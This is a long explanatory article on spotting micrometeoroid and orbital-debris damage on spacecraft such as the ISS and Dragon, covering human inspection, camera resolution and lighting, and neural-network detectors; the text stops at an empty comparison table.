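# Detecting debris damage on spacecraft with deep learning, and the risks of letting detections trigger autonomous responses

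## What debris impacts do to spacecraft, and how people look for the damage

Micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD) are small particles that strike spacecraft at several kilometres per second. Micrometeoroids are natural grains, mostly from comets and asteroids. Orbital debris is human-made and includes fragments of exploded rocket stages and broken satellites, flakes of paint, and droplets of leaked coolant. The strikes leave craters, holes and cracks, and on crewed spacecraft trained people search for them, mainly in photographs. Engineers have begun to try neural networks, programs that learn from example images, for part of that search. A network that found damage reliably would save the analysts time. It could also run on board and trigger a response before anyone on Earth had looked at the picture, which is a much bigger step. Judging either use requires knowing what damage the impacts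 do and how well people find it now.

A collision at these speeds is called a hypervelocity impact. The pressure at the point of contact so far exceeds the strength of both materials that the particle and the surface briefly flow like fluids, and some of the material may melt or vaporise. The resulting crater or hole is wider than the particle. An aluminium ball one millimetre across weighs about 1.5 milligrams. At 7 kilometres per second it carries about 36 joules, as much energy as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 3.7 metres, and it delivers that energy to a spot the size of a pinhead.

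How much wider the mark is than the particle depends on the surface. Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues (*SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign*, 2023) used laboratory shots, most of them at 7 kilometres per second, to estimate the ratio for the two heat-shield materials on SpaceX's Dragon cargo capsule as about ten for one and eleven for the other. They had no such tests for bare metal and assumed a ratio of four based on engineering judgement. The largest particle they inferred from real impacts on the capsules was a piece of steel perhaps 0.45 millimetres across, which left a mark measuring 4.8 by 4.3 millimetres.

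### Particles too small to avoid

NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) puts the number of trackable objects in orbit at about 50,000 and the number of millimetre-sized pieces of debris on the order of 100 million. Operators can steer spacecraft around the tracked objects, and the International Space Station (ISS) had done so 41 times between 1999 and April 2025, according to an earlier issue. They can't do this for millimetre-sized debris because they don't know the orbits of individual pieces. NASA's Goldstone radar in California detects debris down to 2 or 3 millimetres at altitudes below 1,000 kilometres, which lets analysts estimate roughly how many pieces there are. But each piece crosses the beam too quickly for them to work out a precise orbit and usefully predict where it will be the next day.

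A millimetre-sized piece of debris can pierce a satellite's fuel tank or damage its battery, though it will not usually destroy the satellite. Because such pieces are so numerous, NASA ranks them as the highest risk of mission-ending penetration in low Earth orbit.

The usual protection against small particles is a Whipple shield, a thin outer sheet that stands a short distance in front of the wall it protects. The particle breaks up on the sheet, and its fragments spread out across the gap and hit the wall over a wide area instead of at one point. Hyde, Lear and Cline report in *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station and its Sensitivity to Particle Size* that two-wall aluminium shields cover about half the area of the station's core modules. Many forward-facing areas, where more debris arrives, have extra layers of ballistic fabric between the walls and can generally stop a 10-millimetre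 aluminium ball at 7 kilometres per second. The Russian Soyuz and Progress vehicles, even with added shielding, stop aluminium particles only up to about 2.5 millimetres. These limits come from laboratory impacts. Laboratory guns reach only about 7 kilometres per second, so engineers depend on computer simulations for faster strikes.

Hyde and colleagues use the term "protection gap" for particles big enough to defeat the shield but too small to track, which in practice means smaller than about 10 centimetres. They calculated a 78.6% chance that at least one particle would penetrate a critical part of the station, such as a pressure wall or a gas tank, between 1998 and 2030. Soyuz and Progress account for most of that risk. Uncertainty about the number of small particles could alone put the figure anywhere from 50% to 90%.

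No such penetration is known so far. But the calculation counts even the smallest possible hole as a failure, and the crew could miss a hole that small because equipment covers most of the inside of the pressure walls and they might blame known leaks for the lost air.

### How inspection in orbit became routine

NASA inspects spacecraft in orbit largely because of the Space Shuttle Columbia accident, which orbital debris did not cause. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the leading edge of the left wing. Nobody inspected the wing during the flight. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage as the shuttle reentered the atmosphere, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

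When the Shuttle flew again in July 2005, on STS-114, the crew scanned the heat shield with a camera and lasers on the end of a long boom. As the orbiter slowly flipped end over end near the station, the station's crew photographed its underside. Moore (2014), in *ISS Inspection Capabilities and Challenges*, traces image analysts' near-real-time support for in-orbit inspection to that flight. Later crews scanned the heat shield a second time towards the end of a mission to catch any MMOD damage that had appeared since the first scan. People on the ground used these inspections to decide whether the orbiter was fit to land.

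NASA formed Moore's team, the Image Science and Analysis Group at Johnson Space Center in Houston, to screen pictures of Shuttle launches and landings after the loss of Challenger in 1986. The group now screens pictures of the station. Scharf explains in *Analyzing an Aging ISS* that visiting Shuttles supplied most of the images of the station's exterior, taken on approach, while docked and while flying around the station before leaving. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, many surfaces became blind spots in the imagery.

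### Searching the station from outside and inside

The ISS had about 12,603 square metres of surface to search in mid-2019, or one and three-quarter football pitches, according to Hyde, Christiansen and Lear's *Observations of MMOD Impact Damage to the ISS*. Solar arrays made up 40% of that area.

An inspection starts on the ground, where the image group plans which pictures it needs. Crew time is scarce, and in 2014 Moore listed general inspection of the station as a lower priority than science and maintenance. Protective plastic panes blur pictures taken through some windows, and a crew member may need up to four hours to remove and reinstall them.

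Most pictures from the US side come from the six side windows of the Cupola, the station's observation dome. Two windows in the Japanese module and a few on the Russian side add other angles. The crew's handheld cameras produced sharper images than any other equipment Moore listed, and an astronaut at a window can cover large areas quickly. Because of the distance, the damage people spot from the windows is typically about 5 millimetres across or larger, Hyde and colleagues report.

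Controllers on the ground can point the cameras on the outside of the station, so using them takes no crew time. In 2014 the main fixed cameras had standard television resolution. At full zoom they could show a detail of about 6 millimetres from 7.6 metres away, and about 13 millimetres from twice that distance. By 2019 the station had high-definition cameras outside, but they were still far from the surfaces they viewed, so a mark under a millimetre was usually hard to see.

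The cameras on the robotic arm were little sharper, with a resolution of about 5 millimetres from 7.6 metres away, but operators can bring them to within 36 centimetres of a surface. Operators use them, for example, to survey a Soyuz capsule before its crew flies home. Someone has to work out every joint angle of the arm in advance, and Moore warned that the view might still not be good enough.

Spacewalkers get closer to the damage than anyone else. They wear helmet cameras and typically carry a handheld camera as well, and they find many small marks that don't show up in pictures taken through windows. But they go outside to do other work, and according to Moore's slides, spacewalks leave no time for dedicated surveys.

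The images then go down to Houston, where analysts look for anything that has changed or is out of place. With MMOD, they care most about strikes that could make hardware fail and sharp crater edges that could cut a spacewalker's glove. Scharf describes the database where they record their findings. Clicking on a component in an exploded drawing of the station brings up a list of the findings on it, and other tables show the possible sharp edges for each planned spacewalk. According to NASA's *Inspections & Surveys*, the same team presents urgent findings to the managers who have to decide what to do.

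By late 2019 the image database held 380 records tagged as MMOD, some of which covered several impacts. These records were far from a full count of impacts on the station. Hyde and colleagues mention many hundreds of craters and penetrations in high-resolution photographs of the solar arrays alone.

### Deciding what made a mark

After finding a mark, inspectors still have to work out what caused it. A dark spot on a thermal blanket could be an impact, a scuff from handling, a stain or a fault in the material. Large impacts tend to be recognisable, but small ones are less distinct, and Hyde and colleagues say that telling them from other marks is difficult even at close range.

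Analysts compare the shape of an unknown mark with typical impacts in the same material. They know what those look like because NASA has fired particles at samples of station shields and equipment in thousands of laboratory tests. The comparison settles only some cases. Collins and Lear (2024), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence Deep Learning to Visually Identify Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Impacts*, list factors that can change how an impact looks in a photograph, including lighting, depth, material, fabric coverings, the lens and distance. They also list the analyst's experience, which implies that two competent people may disagree.

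Returned hardware allows a much better answer, but the Dragon inspections show that getting it takes a lot of work. An inspector holds a flashlight almost parallel to the surface, so that small dents cast shadows, and examines it with a 15-power magnifier. The inspector flags anything suspicious, and the team then discards marks that clearly came from tools or handling. It photographs the rest through a handheld microscope at 25 to 200 times magnification and measures the depth of each crater where it can. The team could not measure depth for about 30% of the Dragon marks. Last, the inspectors compare their pictures with photographs of the same surface before launch. This comparison typically reclassified a few marks on each capsule from "suspected MMOD" to "not MMOD", even though specialists had already examined them under a microscope.

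For some marks, the team also cuts out a plug of material around the crater so that an electron microscope with an X-ray detector can identify traces of the particle. Iron, chromium and nickel together point to steel, and so to debris, while sulphur with iron and nickel points to a meteoroid. By late 2023 the laboratory had analysed six of the 40 plugs from the first series of Dragon capsules.

As of 2019, NASA's database of returned station hardware held 1,407 impact records from 52 inspections. The 2023 Dragon paper lists 315 impacts over 20 flights, 45 more than the 2019 table had for the same capsule, so the total must now be at least 1,452. It will rise again once the team adds its inspections of the newer Dragon model. NASA's hypervelocity impact group gives a less precise figure, citing evidence of thousands of impacts in returned hardware and photographs combined.

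These totals depend heavily on how people searched. Inspectors recorded three impacts on one cargo module after its first flight to the station in the Shuttle's payload bay, with six days of exposure, and 123 after its fifth, with nine days. Exposure time cannot explain a forty-fold difference, and a more thorough search probably explains much of it. Inspectors of the Orion capsule from the Artemis I mission found about as many mid-sized craters as the models predicted but fewer small ones, a result that NASA's presentation calls consistent with other programmes. The models may predict too many small particles, or people may overlook small craters even when they examine the hardware directly.

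### Scoring an inspection

Comparing a network with these inspectors requires separate names for the ways an inspection can succeed or fail. Suppose ten of 100 photographs of spacecraft panels show real impact damage. An inspector flags 17 photographs, eight that show real damage and nine that show only shadows and scuffs.

Sensitivity is the share of damaged items that the inspector flags, here eight out of ten, or 80%. Specificity is the share of undamaged items that the inspector correctly leaves unflagged, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are damaged, here eight out of 17, or 47%. Despite the high specificity, someone who acted on every flag would be wrong more often than right.

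The station's 380 records cannot be scored this way because they list only the marks people found. Calculating the sensitivity of the window photographs would require knowing how many marks the analysts missed, and nobody knows that for surfaces that never return to Earth.

Ground review means that people on Earth check a detection before the spacecraft acts on it. Detections on the station already get this review because the people who find the damage are on the ground. Ground review takes time, a radio link and enough people who know both image analysis and impacts. However, a mistaken detection takes only some minutes of an analyst's time, and a second person can catch the mistake before the spacecraft responds.

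Collins and Lear write that this system works well, and that a network might improve its speed and "possibly the accuracy" of its results. They seem right to be more confident about speed, since a computer can go through photographs faster than a team of specialists. Better accuracy is harder to show, because the network has to be compared with people whose own accuracy is largely unmeasured. When they wrote this, they had just started and were training a first model on flat surfaces.

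A NASA team in Houston had also pursued a similar aim in 2017, when it trained a network to tag handrails in photographs of the station's exterior, a job that Wang, in *Deep Learning for Space Applications*, calls manual and laborious. According to RTInsights' *Houston, We Have an Innovation*, NASA also developed a program for the robotic arm that analyzes the live picture from the arm's camera, gives the operator the commands for a good grasp, and can detect physical defects on the target. NASA built it for astronauts who had relied on flight controllers for guidance and can now get it from the software, though a person still operates the arm.

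Most satellites have no crew, no windows and no image group. In October 2024 the Lithuanian company NanoAvionics found a 6-millimetre hole in a solar panel of its satellite MP42, because the satellite's own camera happened to photograph it. PetaPixel's *Satellite Takes Selfie to Show it Was Hit by Space Debris* (2024) reports that the camera had not photographed that panel for 18 months, so the company could not tell when the particle had struck. It also could not tell whether the particle was debris or a micrometeoroid. The satellite had kept working throughout. Faster image analysis would not have helped, because there were no pictures of the panel from those months to analyse. Sensors that register impacts could at least supply the date, and the Southwest Research Institute in Texas has built and tested such a system (SwRI, 2025).

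## Taking images in which the damage can be seen

A photograph of a damaged panel may not show the damage. The hole may cover less than one pixel or lie in deep shadow, or the panel may reflect the Sun into the lens. A detector is a trained neural network that marks possible damage in an image and gives each mark a score. It cannot recover detail that the camera did not record, so image quality limits the sensitivity of any detector.

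### How much surface one pixel covers

A single formula gives the size of the patch of surface that each pixel covers:

pixel size on the surface = sensor pixel pitch × distance ÷ focal length

The pixel pitch is the spacing of the pixels on the camera's sensor, and a longer focal length gives a narrower, more magnified view. With a pixel pitch of 4 micrometres and a 400 mm lens, each pixel covers 0.2 mm of a panel 20 metres away (0.004 mm × 20,000 mm ÷ 400 mm), so a 5 mm hole spans 25 pixels. With a 50 mm lens at 100 metres, each pixel covers 8 mm, and the same hole fills at most about 31% of a pixel's area. Even a perfectly black hole in a white panel would dim that pixel by less than a third, and a small stain could do the same.

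People can spot very small marks when they don't have to identify them. In the early 1990s, in *Remote Surface Inspection System*, Hayati, Balaram and colleagues had people search a mock-up of a space station tank through a camera on a robotic arm. They were 91% accurate on marks one pixel across and 93% accurate on marks ten pixels across. People looking at the tank directly scored 94% and 97% and finished in less than half the time. The marks were substitutes for impacts, on a known surface in a laboratory, and nobody had to work out what had caused them. Telling a crater from a stain takes more pixels, because the image has to show the shape of the rim and the shadow inside it.

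Viewing a panel at an angle reduces the number of pixels that cover the damage. At 60 degrees off the perpendicular, a round hole appears half as wide in one direction, so the 25-pixel hole measures about 25 by 12 pixels.

The long lens also makes focus and motion harder to manage. At 20 metres, with its aperture at f/8, it keeps defocus blur within one pixel only over a depth of about 16 centimetres. Handrails, boxes and cables can stand further than that from the wall behind them. If the surface drifts across the view at 10 centimetres per second, it moves 1 mm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. That smears the image by five pixels with the long lens at 20 metres, but by only an eighth of a pixel with the 50 mm lens at 100 metres. A shorter exposure reduces the smear but collects less light, which is a problem on surfaces that are already dim.

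### Sunlight, shadow and glare

A spacecraft at the station's altitude circles the Earth about every 93 minutes and usually spends part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Even on the daylight side, one part of the spacecraft can block the Sun from another (self-shadowing). Because there is no air to scatter sunlight, only light reflected from the Earth and nearby hardware reaches the shaded surface, which can look almost black in an image.

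The Sun's angle changes how a crater looks. Hyde and colleagues measured a depth of 1.38 mm for the 4.8 mm crater on a Dragon capsule. If its walls were vertical, a Sun 15 degrees above the surface would cast a shadow about 5 mm long, covering the whole crater. At 60 degrees the shadow would shrink to 0.8 mm, or four pixels in the long-lens example. On a station that keeps one side towards the Earth, the Sun's direction can change by 45 degrees in about 12 minutes. Two pictures from the same orbit can therefore show the same crater as a dark disc and as a faint crescent, and a detector may lose accuracy in light unlike that of its training images.

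Too much light also destroys detail. *∂LITE* (Naylor, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes how sunlight reflecting off shiny surfaces drives pixels to their maximum value, spills into neighbouring pixels and causes lens flare. It cites real images from ADRAS-J, a spacecraft that the company Astroscale sent to photograph a discarded Japanese rocket stage at close range. ADRAS-J took good pictures over much of its inspection orbit, but reflections made some of the others uninformative.

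At short range, an inspector can light the surface with its own lamp. Hayati and colleagues photographed a surface with the lamp on and again with it off, then subtracted the second image from the first. This left an image that looked as if only the lamp had lit the scene, which made later images easier to compare with earlier ones even when the outside light had changed. The method works only if sunlight has not saturated the pixels and the lamp is bright enough to register against the Sun.

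Different lamps also reveal different kinds of damage. A 1998 Tech Briefs article described a system that scanned the Space Shuttle's radiators on the ground from about 0.6 metres away, using flashes short enough to prevent blur from the camera's motion. A ring flash around the lens gave even light that showed punctures and scratches. A second lamp projected a grid from the side, and software used distortions in the grid to find large dents and loose tape.

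### What an impact looks like on each surface

Some impact damage is easy to see. In December 2023 the astronaut Andreas Mogensen photographed a hole that an impact had made in the station's robotic arm in 2021 and called the sight "quite dramatic", according to ESA's *Pierced Canadarm2* (2023). Most marks are far smaller, and their appearance depends on the material. The examples below come from real spacecraft.

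Craters are clearest on bare aluminium, where they are usually round with a raised lip. In *Surveys of Returned ISS Hardware for MMOD Impacts*, Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues recorded 58 craters on two airlock panels that had spent almost nine years in orbit. All but two were nearly circular, and the largest circular one measured 1.8 mm. The 2-millimetre panel had bulged behind that crater, but the front showed little sign of this damage. In slanting sunlight, a crater shows a bright arc and a dark arc. A rivet head shows the same arcs with their positions swapped, so an analyst who doesn't know where the Sun was can mistake one for the other. Scratches, tool marks and bright reflections on the metal also make craters harder to identify.

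Woven silica cloth, or beta cloth, covers much of the station's insulation. An impact leaves a small hole, sometimes with melted fibres around it. On a cloth cover from one of the station's docking ports, inspectors with magnifiers flagged 34 suspicious spots. Under a microscope, they confirmed 26 as impacts and rejected the other eight. The holes ranged from 0.13 mm to about 1 mm and averaged 0.45 mm, or just over two pixels in the long-lens example. Seams, folds, shadows and stains can look like damage from a distance. The cloth can also tear much more widely than the layers below it. Hyde and colleagues report that in 2007 spacewalkers found a damaged patch of 30 by 60 mm in the outer fabric of a Russian module's blanket, over a hole of only 5 by 9 mm.

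Craters in a coated heat shield are less distinct. The coating flakes away around the pit, so the visible mark is wider than the pit. On Dragon's main heat-shield coating, inspectors generally found nothing smaller than about 1 mm, even with the capsule in front of them. Tool marks can look like impacts, and charring made real impacts very hard to find on the side that heated most during reentry. One view may not be enough, since an oblique photograph of the 4.8 mm crater showed its lopsided shape better than one taken from directly above.

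Damage to solar cells can spread well beyond the impact. On one of the station's arrays, a particle made a 7 mm hole and cut a diode, a part that protects a string of cells from overheating. Current then built up and burned through the edges of three cells over a length of nearly 40 cm. A detector trained only on round holes could miss this burn. Another panel has a similar burn but no obvious impact, so debris may not have caused it. Array images also contain regular dark gaps between cells and strong reflections from their cover glass.

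Impacts are easier to see on radiators, where they typically show up as dark spots on a pale panel, but a spot's width is a poor guide to the damage underneath. NASA's *In Situ Measurements* reports that on a radiator returned from the Hubble Space Telescope, large impacts had flaked off the surrounding white paint, while other craters stayed entirely within the paint layer. Paint can also chip or stain without an impact. The Shuttle's radiators usually had no more than five damage sites on over 111 square metres, but inspectors sometimes found hundreds, along with hundreds of harmless marks that looked like damage at first glance. Some stains need a much closer look. SatNews' *VIPR Inspect System Determines Cause Of ISS Robot Arm Discoloration* (2022), which retells a lens maker's case study, describes how NASA used a special close-up camera to examine one on the space station's robot arm.

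One window of the Russian Zvezda module has a crater 3 to 5 mm across. The broken glass in and around a crater scatters light, so the crater can look bright against a dark background and nearly vanish against a bright one. The windows have several panes, and reflections of cabin lights can look like small craters, as can dirt. A second picture from a slightly different position helps identify reflections, because they shift across the glass.

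### Planning an inspection around the light

Software that plans an inspection has to record which surfaces the camera has covered, and that record can be badly wrong. Valluri and Riviere (2026), in *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested this with rendered images. In their simulator, a small spacecraft with one camera flew around a model of the Lunar Gateway, NASA's design for a space station near the Moon, in orbits around the Earth. The planner first chose a path on which the spacecraft could circle the Gateway with little or no thrust, then chose where to aim the camera to inspect as many of 200 surface points as possible. Between runs, the researchers changed only the rule for counting a point as inspected.

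The geometric rule required the point to be in range, in the camera's field of view, at a favourable angle and unobstructed. Closer points received a higher probability of detection. The illumination-band rule dropped the effect of distance and required the point to face the Sun. It also required the point's brightness, calculated from a standard reflection formula, to be between 0.20 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

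The image-based rule scores each view using the picture itself. Valluri and Riviere trained a network on small rendered patches to name the component in each one, such as a solar panel or an airlock, and to compress the patch into a short code from which it could rebuild the picture. The network also outputs a variance, which measures its uncertainty about the code and tends to be high for dark, blocked and glaring patches. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + variance), so a variance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8 and a variance of 4 gives 0.2.

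The researchers then measured how bright each point was in the camera image when the planner first counted it as inspected:

| Rule | Mean brightness | Points brighter than 0.25 | Points at zero brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.04 | 6.0% | 83.5% |
| Illumination band | 0.02 | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Image-based | 0.57 | 81.6% | 0% |

The geometric rule tests distance, angle and line of sight but not lighting, so the planner can count a surface as inspected even when the camera records a black image. In one run, it counted points on a completely dark module five seconds after the start.

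The illumination band does not fix this, because its formula uses only the direction of the Sun and ignores shadows cast by the Earth or other parts of the station. *Fuzzy-Based Control Method for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection with Minimal Fuel Consumption* (2025) makes a similar simplification, treating every point on the Sun-facing side of the target as lit.

The geometric planner works well enough when the light happens to be good. It captured 12 points at a brightness above 0.25, and their brightness averaged 0.66, against 0.50 for the image-based planner on the same points. Valluri and Riviere also scored each planner by the others' rules. The image-based planner scored best under its own rule, as expected, but the paper's text and its table rank the other two in opposite orders, so the brightness figures are more dependable.

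The study measures image quality and the recognition of components, and Valluri and Riviere leave damage detection to future work. It also assumes perfect navigation, taking the exact positions of both spacecraft from the simulator. A low variance partly means that a patch resembles the training images. A badly torn panel might look so different from them that it stays listed as uninspected, and the planner could not tell whether damage or poor light was the cause. A more useful record would keep the pixel size, sharpness and brightness of the best image of each surface, and list the surface as uninspected until all three were good enough to show the smallest damage of interest.

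Naylor and colleagues reduced glare by changing the inspector's orbit. Their program renders the target along a trial orbit, estimates how much sunlight reflects towards the camera, and adjusts the orbit step by step to reduce it without straying too far from the target. In simulated inspections, the share of saturated pixels, which hold no usable detail, fell from 26.0% to 20.5% on the Hubble telescope and from 5.76% to 2.72% on CloudSat, a smaller satellite. The simulation ignored motion blur and treated all materials as equally shiny.

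### Fixed cameras, robotic arms and free-flying inspectors

A fixed camera needs no manoeuvre and gives nearly the same view every time. That suits change detection, which finds damage by comparing a new image with an earlier one of the same surface. NASA's Orion capsule has four cameras on its solar array wings (Melendrez, *Orion Imaging Capabilities*). One of them photographed the capsule during a routine external inspection on the second day of the Artemis II mission (NASA, *Orion Snaps a Selfie During External Inspection*, 2026). Fixed cameras suit small spacecraft better than large ones. Hayati and colleagues judged it impractical to mount enough of them to cover a whole space station, so they turned to a robotic arm.

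The best demonstration of using a robotic arm to image real impacts is a survey of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. In *Measuring Impact Craters on the ISS Columbus Module*, Putzar, Gulde and colleagues (2018) compared using the station's arm with sending out a spacewalker with a handheld camera. Time was limited because a new platform was about to cover part of the surface. ESA (2019) reports that the arm began its scan on 6 September 2018. Fraunhofer EMI's *A treasure for science* reports that an automated process identified several thousand craters in the video, from less than half a millimetre to about 8 mm across.

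That is a big improvement on the 5 mm or so that people can spot from the windows, mostly because the cameras are closer to the surface. Scaled to the arm cameras' closest approach of 36 centimetres, their resolution would be about 0.24 mm.

Putzar (2020), in *Finding craters on video data of the ISS Columbus Module surface*, explains that the team had to find the craters and also work out where each video frame lay on the module. The arm's procedures gave the start and end of each row but not enough information about speed, so the team calculated the camera's movement from the video. The software then followed each crater across several frames to estimate its size. To check these estimates, the team made a crater with a laboratory gun and measured it in the same way. This check could not show how many craters the software had missed.

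Alfaro, Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *Markerless Multi-Modal Autonomous Robotic Inspection of Large Space Structures*, automated more of the process. Their robotic arm carries a colour and depth camera, a thermal camera, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar first scans the structure to find its rough size. Software then chooses viewpoints around the structure, points the cameras at its centre and plans movements that avoid collisions. The arm stops before each picture to reduce motion blur, and the system records the camera's position with every image so that a program can build a 3D model. The thermal camera could be useful on solar arrays, where a hot spot might reveal a damaged circuit before the cells burn through.

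The system photographed the structure from all sides in simulation, where the arm was on a moving base. In the laboratory, the base was fixed and the arm could reach only the front. Neither test measured damage detection, and the laboratory test did not reproduce the lighting in orbit. Three decades earlier, Volpe had described an inspection arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that worked under a robotic lamp imitating the changing sunlight.

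A free-flying inspector can reach the sides that no arm or window covers. It needs little fuel to do this, because a small difference between its orbit and the target's makes it loop around the target naturally. ADRAS-J has shown that a spacecraft can closely inspect even an uncooperative object. The drawbacks are distance, motion and light. The inspector usually has to stay much further away than an arm camera, so it needs a long lens, which has a narrow range of focus and is sensitive to blur. Moving closer would capture finer surface detail but leave less room to avoid a collision.

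## Training a network when few real impacts have been photographed

Most detectors use a convolutional network to compute a damage score from a photograph's pixel values. The network detects small patterns first and combines them into larger ones. It learns these patterns from labelled images, but few labelled images of real impacts exist. Researchers have therefore trained networks on substitutes ranging from laboratory craters to scratched steel, and a network trained this way can learn patterns that don't reliably indicate damage on a real spacecraft.

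### From pixels to a score

The network's basic tool is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds the results. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −8 in the centre and 1 in the other eight cells. The sum is zero on an evenly lit panel. It is 8 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.8 on a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 surrounded by pixels of brightness 0.8, and 1.8 just inside the edge of a straight shadow with the same two brightnesses. The network then subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. With a threshold of 2, the output is 2.8 for the dark pixel and zero for the shadow edge.

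A working network has many filters in each layer, and each layer applies its filters to the output of the one before. Early layers respond to edges and spots. Later ones can respond to a combination such as a dark disc with a bright arc along one side. The last layer boils everything down to a single number z and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95.

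During training, a loss function measures how wrong each score is. For a damaged panel the loss is −ln(score), so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For an undamaged panel it is −ln(1 − score). The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over thousands of images. This procedure does not force the network to use the crater. If all the damaged panels in the training set were photographed on the same laboratory bench, responding to the bench would reduce the loss just as well.

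Small damage can also disappear before the network's first filter is applied, because many networks shrink the photograph to a fixed size. If a photograph 6,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 640, a 25-pixel hole becomes less than three pixels wide. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), a study of wind-turbine blades, points out that most models combining vision with language shrink images to 224 or 336 pixels, which would make the same hole about one pixel wide. The study's own detector can instead process a large photograph in tiles at full resolution. This keeps the detail but multiplies the computing, because a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels needs at least 70 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels.

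### One label, a box or an outline

The easiest design to train is whole-image classification, which needs one label per picture and returns one score for each category. NASA used it to check spacewalkers' gloves. Wang describes how the team sorted 100 photographs into good, bad and repairable, trained a network on them and ran it on an onboard computer, which reduced the need to send pictures to mission control. The slides describe the result as very good but give no accuracy figure. Glove wear is real damage, but classifying it is much easier than searching a station's exterior, because every picture shows the same kind of object close up. A single label is also of little use for a solar array that already has hundreds of craters, since every picture of it would count as damaged. The design works better on small cut-outs, and in *Automatic detection of impact craters on Al foils*, Jaeger,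 Butterworth and colleagues (2021) used a convolutional network to find dust craters in foil that a spacecraft had brought back to Earth.

A box detector also locates the damage. The best-known family is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which predicts boxes, damage types and scores for the whole image in one pass. Somebody has to draw a box around every mark in the training images. In testing, a predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

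That rule penalises the same position error more heavily when the damage is small. Suppose the true box is 4 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size 1 pixel too far right and 1 pixel too low. The boxes share 9 of the 23 pixels they cover, or 39%, so the detection counts as a miss. The same error on a 40-pixel box leaves an overlap of 91%. Researchers usually summarise the results as mAP0.5, which averages precision over the range of sensitivities the detector can reach and then over the damage types, with 100 as a perfect score.

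Pixel segmentation also gives the area and shape of the damage, but someone has to trace every mark in the training images. On a painted radiator, they must decide whether to trace the pit or the much larger patch of flaked paint around it. A network trained on a mixture of the two will give widths that nobody can interpret.

People label images slowly and make mistakes. Wang lists both problems among the lessons of NASA's handrail detector, along with too few images from different angles and in different light. Software can draw the labels, but it makes mistakes too. Sam, Sathe and colleagues (2025), in *A New Dataset and Performance Benchmark for Real-time Spacecraft Segmentation*, used a general segmentation model to outline whole spacecraft. The images most like those from a damage inspection were the 509 close views, in which the spacecraft filled more than half the frame. The team corrected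 faulty outlines by hand in 98 of them.

### Comparing a surface with its own past

The simplest form of change detection needs no damage labels. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory chose it for its inspection arm. Zhao (2020) recounts in *Robotic Non-Destructive Testing of Manmade Structures* that the software corrected for ambient light, aligned the new image with the reference image and searched for differences between them. Rivets, old stains and known craters should cancel out because they appear in both images.

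Unchanged features cancel only if the two pictures are well aligned. If one picture is shifted by a single pixel, the edge of every cable and handrail produces a difference as strong as a small crater's. The engineers also named changes in lighting and harmless changes to the surface as problems. Harmless changes are common on a working station because crews move equipment, and thruster exhaust and outgassing leave deposits. The findings database that Scharf describes could help rule out changes analysts already know about.

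A moving camera rarely returns to the same place, so several groups are working on 3D models that can supply a reference picture from any viewpoint. A popular method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw a view, the program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back. It then compares the result with a photograph taken from the same position and adjusts the blobs until the two match. *In-Situ Reconstruction of the International Space Station Using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) used this method with Astrobee, NASA's free-flying robot, to model the inside of the station, starting from 1.5 million points.

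The outside of a spacecraft is harder to model because the shadows keep moving. *Improved 3D Gaussian Splatting of Unknown Spacecraft Structure* (2025) adds the directions of the Sun and the camera to the colour calculation and works out the shadows separately. Its tests used rendered images of three spacecraft and started with 10,000 points taken from the surface of the true 3D model, which an inspector would not have for an unknown satellite. *From Pixels to Primitives* (2026) uses splatting models to look for changes in general scenes. These studies show that such reference models are becoming practical, but none measured whether a crater a few pixels wide would still appear in the model. A model that reproduces a panel well overall could still smooth the crater away or introduce a small flaw that looks like one.

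### Learning what undamaged surfaces look like

Anomaly detection needs no examples of damage, because the network is trained only on normal images and then flags images that differ from them. Reconstruction methods, one of two families described in *VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026), learn to reproduce normal images. They rely on the network reproducing defects poorly, so that the reconstruction error reveals them. This often fails, because a good image generator can reproduce defects too.

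The other family compares features, the numbers that a network trained on other pictures produces for each patch of an image. PatchCore, for example, stores the features of a selection of normal patches and scores each new patch by its distance from the nearest stored one. PaDiM instead keeps the average and spread of the features at each position in the frame. PaDiM should therefore suit a fixed camera on a solar panel, where the same hinge always appears in the same place, better than a camera flying around a satellite.

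Genilotti and colleagues tested seven feature-based methods on real pictures of the Moon and Mars and concluded that they can find rare features with networks small enough to run on board. The anomalies in the Moon set were craters, but lunar craters are far larger than the marks on a spacecraft and look quite different. One test is more relevant to spacecraft. The team deliberately put anomalies into 5% of the training set, because nobody can guarantee that a large collection of "normal" images contains none. Images of a station that has been in orbit for more than 25 years would certainly contain some. If photographs of cratered solar arrays go into the training set as normal, the network may learn to accept craters.

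Anomaly detection has already run in orbit on images of the sea. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) describes software for a small European satellite that learns the normal state of the sea and flags departures from it, with an optional second stage to characterise known phenomena. The team had to develop it on simulated images, because no real ones from the satellite's camera in orbit existed before launch, and then reassess it with real ones. A damage detector on a new spacecraft would start in the same position. It would also flag many harmless features, and a list of anomalies would not show which were damage, because an unfamiliar antenna, a loose strap and a hole all depart from normal.

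| Design | What people must supply | What it returns | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
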